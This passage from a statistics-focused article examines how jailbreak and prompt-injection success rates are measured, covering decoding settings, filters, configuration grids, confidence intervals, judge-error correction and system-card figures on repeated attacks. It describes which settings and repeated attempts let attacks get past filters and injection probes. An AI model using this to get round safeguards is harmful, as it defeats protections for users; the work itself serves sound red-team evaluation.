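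These percentages measure lost refusals, not attack success. A model should answer about half of the 2,650 prompts, so some of the lost refusals were for harmless requests. A response that doesn't refuse may also be useless to an attacker. And because Howard and colleagues selected prompts that the model had refused, the labels could change only from refusal to non-refusal. Prompts that a model answers under greedy decoding but sometimes refuses when it samples would offset part of the effect in an average over all prompts. The experiment is good evidence that a greedy test misses prompts that could work for an attacker who asks again, but it does not show that sampling raises the one-shot rate.

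Greedy decoding is still the right choice for testing a product that uses it and does not let users change it. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses because they make the model's decisions more stable. That stability helps only if the model consistently refuses, and even then an attacker can reword the request.

### Temperature zero does not guarantee one answer

Batching often causes the small rounding differences that can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. A server usually processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of the variation that users see at temperature zero to this dependence on the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also notes that a prompt can produce different tokens when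 it is run alone than when it is run in a batch. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove this variation, because greedy decoding makes no random draws.

When the same prompt is repeated, some models' outputs vary much more than others'. In Larsen's five greedy runs, Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text every time for 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Monteuuis and colleagues asked two commercial models 20 harmless questions ten times each at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chouldechova and colleagues used their own hardware with top-k set to 1 and still saw slightly different responses.

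Most of these differences are too small to affect a success rate. Qwen's text varied for more than 80% of Larsen's prompts, but the label changed for only 9.2%, and the judge caused some of those changes. A greedy rate is therefore fairly repeatable, but ten greedy attempts on the same prompt may not all give the same result.

### System prompts, reasoning, length and filters

Other settings of the target, such as the system prompt, can matter as much as decoding. Larsen's models had no system prompt, whereas commercial products almost always have one. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) treats each pairing of a model with a system prompt as a separate variant. It tests Gemma 3 4B with 100 different system prompts and sends the same 2,622 attack prompts to each variant. This is a sensible way to define the target, because changing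 the system prompt changes the system an attacker faces.

Many recent models can also reason before they respond, and users can often choose how much. The evidence on whether more reasoning makes a model safer is mixed. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) reports attack success rates against GPT-5 on HarmBench of 14% with minimal reasoning, 23% with low and 0% with medium. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), turning on thinking mode lowered Qwen3-8B's share of safe responses under attack from 75.6% to 52.0%. Without an attack, the share fell only from 99.0% to 97.3%, so a tester who sent only plain requests would have seen almost no difference.

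The limit on response length can affect the rate through the judge. The HarmBench researchers found that measured rates fell as the target produced more tokens. Chouldechova and colleagues think it more plausible that the judge makes different errors on longer text than that the extra text made the responses less harmful, since adding words to harmful instructions does not usually remove them. A limit that is too low can also cut off a response before it becomes useful. Howard and colleagues stopped at 128 tokens and Larsen at 512, so they could label the same model's behavior differently.

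External filters can reverse a ranking of attacks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested attacks on models alone and then checked whether safety filters would have caught the prompt or the response. Against Mistral 7B alone, the Adaptive attack succeeded on 99% of prompts and CodeChameleon on 42%. OpenAI's moderation filter let through almost none of the Adaptive attempts but 64% of the CodeChameleon ones.

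That 64% counts every attempt the filter missed, whether or not the response was harmful, so it is not a success rate. If 42% of attempts succeeded on the model and 64% passed the filter, the share that did both is between 6% and 42%. Even 6% is more than Adaptive achieved, so this attack was stronger than Adaptive on the filtered system, despite being weaker on the model alone.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried can be detected by at least one filter, and that earlier studies may have overestimated the practical danger. This conclusion somewhat favors defenders, because it allows a different filter for each attack, while a company has to choose its filters before it knows which attack is coming.

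### The default settings or the attacker's choice

A test that supports a safety claim should fix the settings the attacker cannot change and let the attacker choose the rest. Someone who uses a chatbot through its website usually gets the developer's temperature, system prompt and filters, so a claim about that product should rest on a test with those defaults. A programmer with API access can often choose the temperature and write the system prompt. Someone who downloads an open model controls every setting, including whether to run a filter, so a low attack success rate under the recommended settings is weak evidence of what that person could do.

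When the attacker can choose the settings, the same distinction applies as with attack templates. If the attacker must use one setting for every request, the relevant rate is the highest among the permitted settings. If the attacker can try several settings on each request, the relevant rate is the share of requests that succeed under at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues note that both rates generally rise with the number of options, so neither is very informative unless the tester states that number.

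Chance also inflates the highest measured rate. Suppose every prompt has a 20% chance of success under each of 49 settings, and the tester collects one response to each of 100 prompts per setting. The highest of the 49 measured rates will be about 29% on average. A tester can remove this bias by picking the best setting on one set of prompts and measuring its rate on another.

### Several configurations of one attack

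Attacks have settings of their own, such as a choice of template or a number of rounds. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object that papers often publish the rate for one configuration and that later papers then use it as the attack's standard result. They propose adding the mean rate over all tested configurations and two further measures:

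Variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

Union coverage = share of prompts broken by at least one configuration

A variant sensitivity of 0 means that all configurations do equally well, and a value near 1 means that the best rate is far above the typical one. Maple and colleagues used 100 HarmBench prompts to test an attack that disguises requests with a code. They tried six values for each of the attack's two settings, giving 36 configurations.

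| Target | Best | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 16% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 3% | 0.84 | 43% |

A reader who saw only the 81% for Mistral could wrongly expect the attack to do about that well in any configuration, or wrongly assume that the other 19% of prompts are safe from it. The figures also show why it is unfair for researchers to tune a new attack over many configurations and compare it with an older one run in a single configuration.

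The mean, however, depends on which values the tester puts in the grid, and all of the grids compared here are defensible. One of the two settings controls how many of the 26 letters the code leaves unchanged, and the four lowest of its six values rarely worked on Mistral. Recalculated from the published grid without those four, the mean is 40% and the variant sensitivity is 0.51. With only the highest value, the mean is 66% and the sensitivity is 0.19. The code changes no letters at that value, so a tester could also argue for leaving it out, which cuts the best rate to 28% and the mean to 6%.

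Maple and colleagues ask authors to state how they weight the configurations. This lets readers see the choice, but the choice is still arbitrary. The mean rate describes an attacker who picks a configuration at random from the tester's list. Real attackers would more likely drop configurations that fail, so the best configuration's rate, measured on fresh prompts, is usually more relevant than the mean.

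Union coverage has a different weakness. It is an at-least-once rate over 36 responses per prompt, while the best configuration got only one. The judge therefore also had 36 chances per prompt to record a false success. If every prompt had a success probability of 0.81 in the best configuration, three attempts with it would break about 99% of them. If 81 prompts always succeeded and 19 never did, repeating that configuration would add nothing, and the rise to 100% would come entirely from using different configurations. Maple and colleagues do not give the target's decoding settings, and those settings would help to distinguish these cases.

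Their results for PAIR, an attack that rewrites a request over several rounds, allow a rough comparison between two setups that each permit up to three responses per prompt. On Mistral, one round with each of three templates succeeded on 48% of the prompts, while three rounds with the best template succeeded on 69%. On Qwen3 0.6B, the figures were 66% and 75%. Repeating one template therefore worked better, although the best template was chosen with hindsight and each new round of PAIR builds on earlier responses. Using all three templates for three rounds each succeeded on 88% of the prompts on Mistral, but that took up to nine responses per prompt. To find out how much the variety of templates contributed, a tester would have to compare this result with up to nine responses using only the best template.

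Even the union covers only the configurations the evaluators included, and a fixed set of attacks can understate how often an attacker who adapts to the target would succeed.

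## How uncertain is a reported rate, and how should the interval be computed?

Repeating an attack test usually gives a somewhat different rate, even with the same attack and configuration. The standard error measures how much the rate typically varies over such repetitions. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that, over many repetitions, produces ranges containing the estimand 95% of the time. For large samples, it is roughly the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error and the interval both depend on what changes from one repetition to the next.

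### Where the variation comes from

| Source of variation | When it matters | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts the tester drew | The claim covers requests beyond the list | More prompts |
| Which responses the target generated | The target's output varies between runs | More attempts or more prompts |
| The attack's random seed | The claim is about the attack method, not one finished set of attack prompts | More complete runs of the attack |
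| The judge's verdicts | The judge can change its verdict on the same response | Repeated verdicts or more responses |
| The judge's estimated error rates | The tester corrects the rate for judging errors | More human labels |

The attack's random seed is an easily overlooked source of uncertainty. Some attacks search at random for one string of characters and add it to every prompt. A lucky search raises the success rate on all prompts together, so adding prompts does not average out the luck. If the success rates of such strings have a standard deviation of five percentage points, an estimate of the attack method's success rate based on one string has a standard error of at least five points.

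*Depth, Not Breadth* reran one attack on four defended models with a second seed, again with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. The number of requests on which the attack succeeded at least once went from 67 to 69 for one model and from 22 to 23 for another, and stayed at 22 for a third. For the fourth, where single attempts rarely worked, it fell from 15 to 8. This suggests that at-least-once rates are least stable against the strongest defenses.

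### Prompts and attempts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as draws from a much larger population and splits the variance of the average score into two parts. For a one-shot rate from *n* prompts with *K* attempts each,

Variance = Var(*p*)/*n* + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*nK*).

Var(*p*) measures how much the prompts differ in their success probabilities. E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is the variance of a single attempt, averaged over prompts. If the estimand is the rate on a fixed list, the prompts stay the same in every repetition, so only the E[*p*(1 − *p*)] term remains. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

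Suppose the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, which Feng and colleagues used in their simulations. The one-shot rate is then 9.1%, Var(*p*) is 0.0153 and E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is 0.0673. With 100 prompts and ten attempts each, the results are:

| | Calculation | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider population | √(0.0153/100 + 0.0673/1,000) | 1.5 points | ±2.9 |
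| Fixed list | √(0.0673/1,000) | 0.8 points | ±1.6 |
| All 1,000 attempts treated as independent | √(0.091 × 0.909/1,000) | 0.9 points | ±1.8 |

The last calculation would be correct for 1,000 different prompts with one attempt each. Here it gives an interval that is slightly too wide for the fixed list and far too narrow for the wider population. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis et al., 2026) calculates its intervals this way, from 5,000 pairs of prompt and seed, five for each of 1,000 prompts. If the five runs on each prompt always agreed, the standard error for a wider population would be √5, or about 2.2, times as large as the paper's.

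Adding attempts per prompt lowers the standard error only to a limit. In the Beta example, raising *K* from 10 to 100 lowers the standard error for the wider population from 1.5 to 1.3 points, and no number of attempts per prompt can bring it below 1.2. Spreading the original 1,000 attempts over 1,000 prompts, with one attempt each, would lower it to 0.9.

A tester can calculate either standard error without knowing the distribution of *p*. Let *p̂* be the share of successful attempts on a prompt. For the wider population, the tester divides the standard deviation of the *n* values of *p̂* by √*n*, and the result includes both parts of the variance. For the fixed list, the tester averages *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*K* − 1) over the prompts, divides by *n* and takes the square root. The fixed-list calculation requires at least two attempts per prompt.

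Another common approach is to run the test several times on the same prompts and report the spread of the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this spread leaves out the variation between prompts, so a system that answered the same three prompts on every run would show no spread.

Greedy decoding doesn't solve the problem either. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, because this can replace variation between attempts with variation between prompts, and averaging over repeated attempts removes only the first kind. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and greedy decoding rounds each one to 0 or 1, their variance, Var(*p*), triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The tester would also be estimating the success rate for a different decoding setting.

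### Intervals for small samples and low rates

With one label per prompt, the simplest interval for a wider population uses the normal approximation:

*r* ± 1.96 √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*),

where *r* is the measured rate. It estimates the standard error from the measured rate itself, which goes badly wrong when the rate is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the true rate is 2% and the tester tries 50 prompts. In about 36% of such tests no prompt succeeds, and the formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%. A supposed 95% interval therefore includes the true rate only about 64% of the time.

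The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates are compatible with the result. It keeps every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of *r*, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of from *r*. Solving for the limits gives

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses binomial probabilities without approximation. It excludes a candidate rate only if, were that rate true, the probability of a result at least as high as the one observed, or of one at least as low, would be under 2.5%. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary.

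| Successes on 50 prompts | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 3 | −0.6% to 12.6% | 2.1% to 16.2% | 1.3% to 16.5% |
| 16 | 19.1% to 44.9% | 20.8% to 45.8% | 19.5% to 46.7% |

Researchers disagree about when the normal approximation, which is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), is good enough. Miller recommends it for tests with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. This shortfall is modest, but it is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Attack tests on well-protected systems produce many rates near 0, where the approximation is worst. The Wilson interval takes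 one line of code and works at least as well in large samples, so there is little reason to use anything simpler.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior distribution for the true rate and update it with the results. With a uniform prior, *s* successes in *n* trials give a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *n* − *s*, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 0 successes in 50 trials, the upper limit is 7.0%, almost the same as that of the Wilson interval.

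### What zero successes allow

If the true rate is *a*, all of *n* independent prompts fail with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *a* gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

*a* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For 50 prompts, the bound is 5.8%. The table's 7.1% is higher because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side. Nguyen and colleagues report 81 rates, each from 50 requests, and 17 of them are exactly 0%. Each of those 17 is compatible with a success rate of nearly 6% on a wider population of similar requests, as measured by the same judge. A tester needs 299 prompts without a success to bring the bound below 1%.

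Extra attempts on each prompt lower the upper bound on the success rate for a fixed list, but not necessarily for a wider population. With ten failed attempts on each of 50 prompts, the upper bound on the list's one-shot rate is 0.6%, as it would be for 500 independent trials. But suppose 5% of all requests always succeed and the rest never do. The chance that the 50 prompts include none of the requests that succeed is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, however many attempts the tester makes on each. So without an assumption about how success probabilities vary across requests, the bound for the wider population stays near 6%.

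### Comparing two rates on the same prompts

Suppose attack A succeeds on 40 of 100 prompts and attack B on 30. If the tester had used different prompts for each attack, the variances of the two rates would add, giving the difference a standard error of 6.7 points. The 95% interval would run from −3 to 23 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

If both attacks used the same prompts, the tester can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose 27 prompts fell to both attacks, 13 only to A, 3 only to B and 57 to neither. The tester subtracts B's label from A's on each prompt, which gives 1, 0 or −1, and takes the standard error of the average difference:

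√[(0.13 + 0.03 − 0.10²)/100] = 0.039.

The interval now runs from about 2 to 18 points and excludes zero. Pairing helps because prompts that are easy for both attacks, or hard for both, no longer add noise. For small samples, an exact test on the 16 prompts where only one attack succeeded is safer. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur about 2% of the time.

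Published papers often give only the two rates, not the results for each prompt. Wang studied more than 100,000 pairs of models on capability benchmarks and found that, with one response per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single rate, √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). For a rate of 32% on 50 prompts this is 6.6 points, so a difference would have to exceed about 13 points to be significant. Nobody seems to have checked whether this rule holds for attacks, and the results of two attacks that work in different ways may be less correlated across prompts than those of two models.

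A reader can also work out the worst-case margin of error for a difference between two attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison on Vicuna with the original budgets, rewriting succeeded on 64% of 50 requests and DeepInception on 32%. Even if the two attacks had never succeeded on the same request, the margin of error would be about 26 points, less than the 32-point gap. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that any of their differences are statistically significant, but chance in the choice of requests and responses is unlikely to explain this one.

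### How many prompts a comparison needs

Miller gives a formula for planning a paired comparison. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, the number of prompts is

*n* = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A/*K* + σ²_B/*K*) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance over prompts of the difference between the two success probabilities, and σ²_A and σ²_B are the values of E[*p*(1 − *p*)] for the two systems or attacks. His example, a three-point difference with no variation between attempts, requires 969 questions. He uses 1/9 for ω², but the variances and correlation he assumes give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 727.

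Suppose the attack success probabilities for two systems each roughly follow the Beta distribution from the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. To detect a difference of five points, a tester needs about 470 prompts with one attempt each (470 attempts per system) or about 90 prompts with ten attempts each (900 attempts per system). Using more prompts is therefore better when attempts are limited, and using more attempts per prompt is better when good prompts are hard to write.

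A small pilot test can supply the variances. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* treats its entire first release as a pilot to measure how much variance comes from the attacks, prompts, target systems, judges and human labelers. MLCommons plans to use the results to decide what to sample more widely in the next release.

### Resampling whole prompts

A bootstrap can handle repeated attempts, paired comparisons and more complicated rates with one procedure. The tester draws *n* prompts at random from the test's *n* prompts, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each drawn prompt, the tester includes all its attempts, for both systems in a comparison, and then recalculates the rate or difference. The tester repeats the draw and calculation 10,000 times and uses the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

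If the prompts come in groups, the tester should draw whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question, because a model's answers to them are not independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled when he accounted for the grouping of questions by passage.

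Miller's formula can replace the bootstrap. It multiplies the deviations from the average for every pair of questions in the same group and adds up the products. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects this formula to mixed models and extends the comparison to more than two systems. Miller's formula is safer than a simple mixed model for a list that mixes near-copies with loosely related requests, because it takes the correlations directly from the data instead of assuming that questions are equally correlated in every group.

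Resampling attempts within prompts does not give reliable intervals for at-least-once rates. *Depth, Not Breadth* simulated 100 prompts with a 1% chance of success per attempt, so about 63% of them should have at least one success in 100 attempts. Intervals from resampled attempts included the true rate in only 4% of the simulated tests. If a prompt has one success in 100 attempts, about 37% of resamples omit it, but resampling can never add a success to a prompt that had none, so the resampled rates are almost always too low.

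For a claim about a wider population of prompts, the tester can instead label each prompt by whether any attempt succeeded and compute a Wilson interval. If at least one attempt succeeded on 63 of 100 prompts, the interval is 53% to 72%. For a claim about only the fixed list, this interval is, if anything, too wide.

The bootstrap is also unreliable with small samples. If no prompt succeeded, every resample has a rate of zero, so the interval has zero width. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples, and for grouped questions only a Bayesian model of the groups gave the right coverage. The simulated data came from the same model that the Bayesian analysis assumed, which favored that analysis, but in further tests with other priors it generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

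### The cost of correcting for the judge

A correction for judging errors moves the rate closer to the truth but makes the interval wider. Suppose *r* is the judge's rate on *n* responses, one per prompt, and people have labeled *m*₁ harmful and *m*₀ harmless responses to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that, in this notation, is

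√[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *a*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR − FPR),

where *a* is the corrected rate. The last two terms under the root are the uncertainty from the labeled sample. Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies all three terms. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count before using the formula.

The next table shows the effect for a test of 1,000 prompts with a true rate of 25% and 200 labeled responses, 50 of them harmful.

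| | Judge with TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1 | Judge with TPR 0.7, FPR 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate, uncorrected | 30% ± 2.8 | 40% ± 3.0 |
| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 25% ± 3.6 | 25% ± 7.6 |
| Corrected, error rates estimated from the labels | 25% ± 6.3 | 25% ± 17.6 |
| Human labels alone, without the judge | 25% ± 6.0 | 25% ± 6.0 |
| Human labels and judge combined | 25% ± 4.4 | 25% ± 5.7 |

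The uncorrected intervals are the narrowest, and both miss the true rate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the uncorrected interval almost never included the true value, while the corrected one included it about 95% of the time.

With these numbers, the correction is no better than using the 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two options on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and found that human labels alone would have been more precise than the correction with any of the seven judges they tried. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough as a judge that the correction was more precise than human labels alone.

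The last row of the table uses a method called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares with the standard correction. It starts from the share of harmful responses in the labeled sample and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts:

*a* = *H* + λ(*J*_all − *J*_labeled).

*H* is the share of the labeled sample that people labeled harmful, *J*_all and *J*_labeled are the shares the judge flags in the whole test and in the labeled sample, and λ is a weight chosen to minimize the variance. If the judge flags a larger share of the whole test than of the labeled sample, the sample probably has a slightly lower share of harmful responses than the whole test, so the formula raises the estimate. A poor judge gets a low weight and so has little effect on the estimate.

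The combined method works only if the labeled responses are a random sample of the test's responses. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the labels come from another set with a different share of harmful responses. The standard correction still works when the share differs, but only if the TPR and FPR are the same on both sets, so labeling a random sample of the test's responses is usually better.

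When a test makes several attempts per prompt, a bootstrap can include uncertainty from both the sample of prompts and the estimated TPR and FPR. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes the steps for a study of peer reviews. In a version adapted to attacks, each round draws prompts with all their attempts, draws a new TPR and FPR from binomial distributions based on the labeled sample, and applies the correction.

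Sometimes a tester only needs to know whether the true rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a test for this that caps the chance of approving an unsafe model. Suppose the limit is 5%. With the better judge in the table, a system at the limit would have an expected measured rate of 14%. With 1,000 prompts and known error rates, the tester could approve a system whose measured rate was below about 12%. If the tester has to estimate the error rates from the 200 labels, the cutoff drops to about 9.7%. A perfectly safe system would have a measured rate of 10% on average because of false positives, so it would fail more often than not. More prompts would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 150 labeled harmless responses.

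The choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions also add error, which Messing (2026) measures in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for these choices. As the amount of data grew, ordinary intervals captured the true value less often because they narrowed around a figure that still depended on one judge. Averaging over several judges and instructions reduces this error, but not the mistakes they share.

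### Intervals for extrapolated rates

Forecasting the success rate for more attempts than the tester made adds uncertainty about the shape of the growth curve. Feng and colleagues calculate an interval for SABER's forecast by putting the upper and lower limits of α into the forecasting formula. In the earlier example, an attack with α = 0.37 broke 75% of the prompts after 100 attempts, and the forecast for 1,000 attempts was 89%. If α has a standard error of 0.05, the interval runs from about 87% to 91%.

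This interval treats the 75% as exact. As an estimate for a wider population of prompts, that figure has a standard error of 3.4 points, because it comes from only 159 prompts. Including this error, and treating the two errors as independent, widens the interval to about 85% to 92%. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts and refits the curve each time would also account for any correlation between the errors. Adding prompts reduces the uncertainty most. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, 50 attempts per prompt estimated α almost as precisely as 1,000, while the variance of the estimate kept falling in inverse proportion to the number of prompts.

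Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. SABER's forecast of 82.5% for one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a standard deviation of 1.7 points over five runs, but the measured rate was 88.6%, about three and a half standard deviations higher. The spread between runs shows how stable a forecast is, but not how accurate. A tester can better estimate the total uncertainty by fitting several plausible curves, including one that allows for unbreakable prompts, and reporting the full range of their intervals.

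### Intervals for the best of many configurations

An ordinary interval does not correct for the upward bias in the best of many measured rates. In the earlier example, all 49 settings had a true rate of 20%, but the best measured rate on 100 prompts averaged about 29%. The Wilson interval for 29 successes in 100 is 21% to 39%, which excludes the true rate. Maple and colleagues tested 36 configurations on the same 100 prompts, so the best rate they measured may have the same bias, although the bias is small if one configuration is far ahead of the others.

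An ordinary interval is valid if the tester measures the best setting again on fresh prompts. If no fresh prompts are available, the tester can widen all 49 intervals so that there is a 95% probability that every one contains its true rate. Dividing the 5% error by 49 raises *z* from 1.96 to about 3.3, and the interval for the best setting becomes 17% to 45%.

Newer methods aim for shorter intervals. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, 2026) make the choice of winner slightly random and then calculate the interval conditional on that choice. They report shorter intervals than existing methods and propose using theirs for the top models on leaderboards, among other uses.

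The right correction also depends on which quantity is being estimated. *Valuing Winners* (2026), about randomized experiments, distinguishes the value of the option that is truly best from the value of the option that scored highest in the experiment. An attacker who knows the target well would use the truly best configuration, while a paper that recommends its highest-scoring configuration should report that configuration's own rate. Standard methods for estimating the best option's value fail when the leading options are nearly tied.

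A corrected rate also doesn't establish which option is best. In simulations, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reduced the inflation in the top models' scores, but nearly tied models remained hard to rank.

### What an interval cannot repair

All of these methods describe variation around the rate the test measures, which can differ from the true rate. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, a perfectly safe system tested on 10,000 prompts will get an uncorrected interval of about 4.6% to 5.4%. A larger test would narrow the interval around 5% without moving it closer to the true rate of 0%.

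Adding more prompts from a poor source can make the interval much narrower without making it more informative about real attackers. This would happen, for example, if an uncensored model wrote another 5,000 requests in the style of AdvBench.

Intervals can also make a mismatched comparison look convincing. If the rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG each came from 100 prompts, their Wilson intervals would be 81% to 94% and 23% to 41%. The difference would be statistically significant, even though Generation Exploitation had 392 attempts at each prompt and GCG had one.

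## What do published safety reports let a reader conclude from their rates?

Even a narrow interval is of little use if the reader can't tell what the rate measures. AI developers describe their tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. These cards differ in how much of the estimand they disclose.

### One model, many rates

In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports several tests of prompt injection, attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Without filters made specifically for prompt injection, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.07% to 56.87%. These rates don't contradict each other, because they estimate different quantities. Three of the tests compare as follows:

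| | Gray Swan benchmark | Shade, coding tasks | Browser tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per attempt | 0.1% | 9.26%, or 56.87% with a stronger attacker | 2.64% |
| Attacks | 1,804 from public competitions, in 37 scenarios | From an automated attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios | Developed against Claude Opus 4.7, in 110 environments |
| Target | Fable 5.1 with general filters | Fable 5.1 with general filters | The same, inside the Claude Cowork product |
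| Attempts per scenario | 1, 10 or 15 | 200 | 10 |
| Judge | Not stated | Not stated | A program that checks the environment |
| Requests the general filters block | An older model answers, and its result counts | Same | Same |
| Attempts without a valid response | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Interval | None | None | None |

The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark with model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan also makes Shade, the automated attacker.

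The benchmark's 0.1% rate comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% interval would be 0.02% to 0.16%. But the runs cover only 37 scenarios, so the interval for a broader population of tasks could be much wider.

The average also combines types of task with very different rates. With 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time overall, but 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface. The rates were 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. These figures imply that the graphical tasks had roughly a fifth of the weight in the overall rate. For a company that uses Fable 5.1 mainly to operate desktop software, 4.1% is therefore a better starting point.

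For jailbreaks, the card's summary gives the result of a search instead of a rate. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, but that doesn't show how often less serious jailbreaks work.

### One attempt and 200

Shade made 200 attempts at each of the 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic publishes the share of attempts that succeeded, which is a one-shot rate, and the number of scenarios with at least one success. For Fable 5.1, the original attacker succeeded on 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%), and a headline could cite either figure.

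If every scenario had a 9.26% chance of success per attempt, 200 attempts at each would almost certainly have broken all 40. The nine unbroken scenarios must be much harder, but 200 failures are still compatible with a success probability of up to about 1.5% per attempt.

The results for the stronger version of Shade show how filters can lower one rate and barely affect the other. Anthropic's injection probes inspect what an agent's tools return before the model acts on it. All three models below had their reasoning mode on:

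| | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38/40 | 12.80% | 36/40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40/40 | 18.21% | 40/40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36/40 | 15.76% | 35/40 |

The probes stopped more than three quarters of the successful attempts on Fable 5.1, but the attacker still got through at least once in all but four scenarios. The probes would therefore help a great deal if an attacker had only one chance, but very little if the attacker could try 200 times unnoticed. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually can't do this, because they don't know the exact system they are attacking and repeated attempts make detection more likely. It also points out that Shade trained on the test scenarios. Both points are reasonable, but the card doesn't estimate how many attempts a real attacker would get.

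The choice of attacker also changed the ranking. The original Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1, but Opus 5 did much worse than Fable 5.1 against the stronger version on the same 40 scenarios.

Earlier models show the same growth with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for Opus 4.5 of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If all targets had been equally hard, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The reported rate is close to this upper limit at ten attempts but far below it at 100, as we would expect when some targets are much harder than others.

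For Opus 4.6 operating a computer, VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. The last two rates match 11 and 8 successes in 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's computer-use test for Fable 5.1 has 14 scenarios. If the Opus 4.6 test also had 14, the safeguards' apparent benefit of 21 points comes from three scenarios.

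In January 2025, US government testers at NIST published a technical post on agent hijacking that compared single with repeated attempts. The Gray Swan benchmark, on which a US government body later collaborated, gives rates for several limits on the number of attempts.

### When a filter hands the request to another model

Fable 5.1's general filters screen for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests. When a filter blocks a request, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A block is therefore an intercurrent event after which the run continues, much as a diabetes patient continues on rescue medication.

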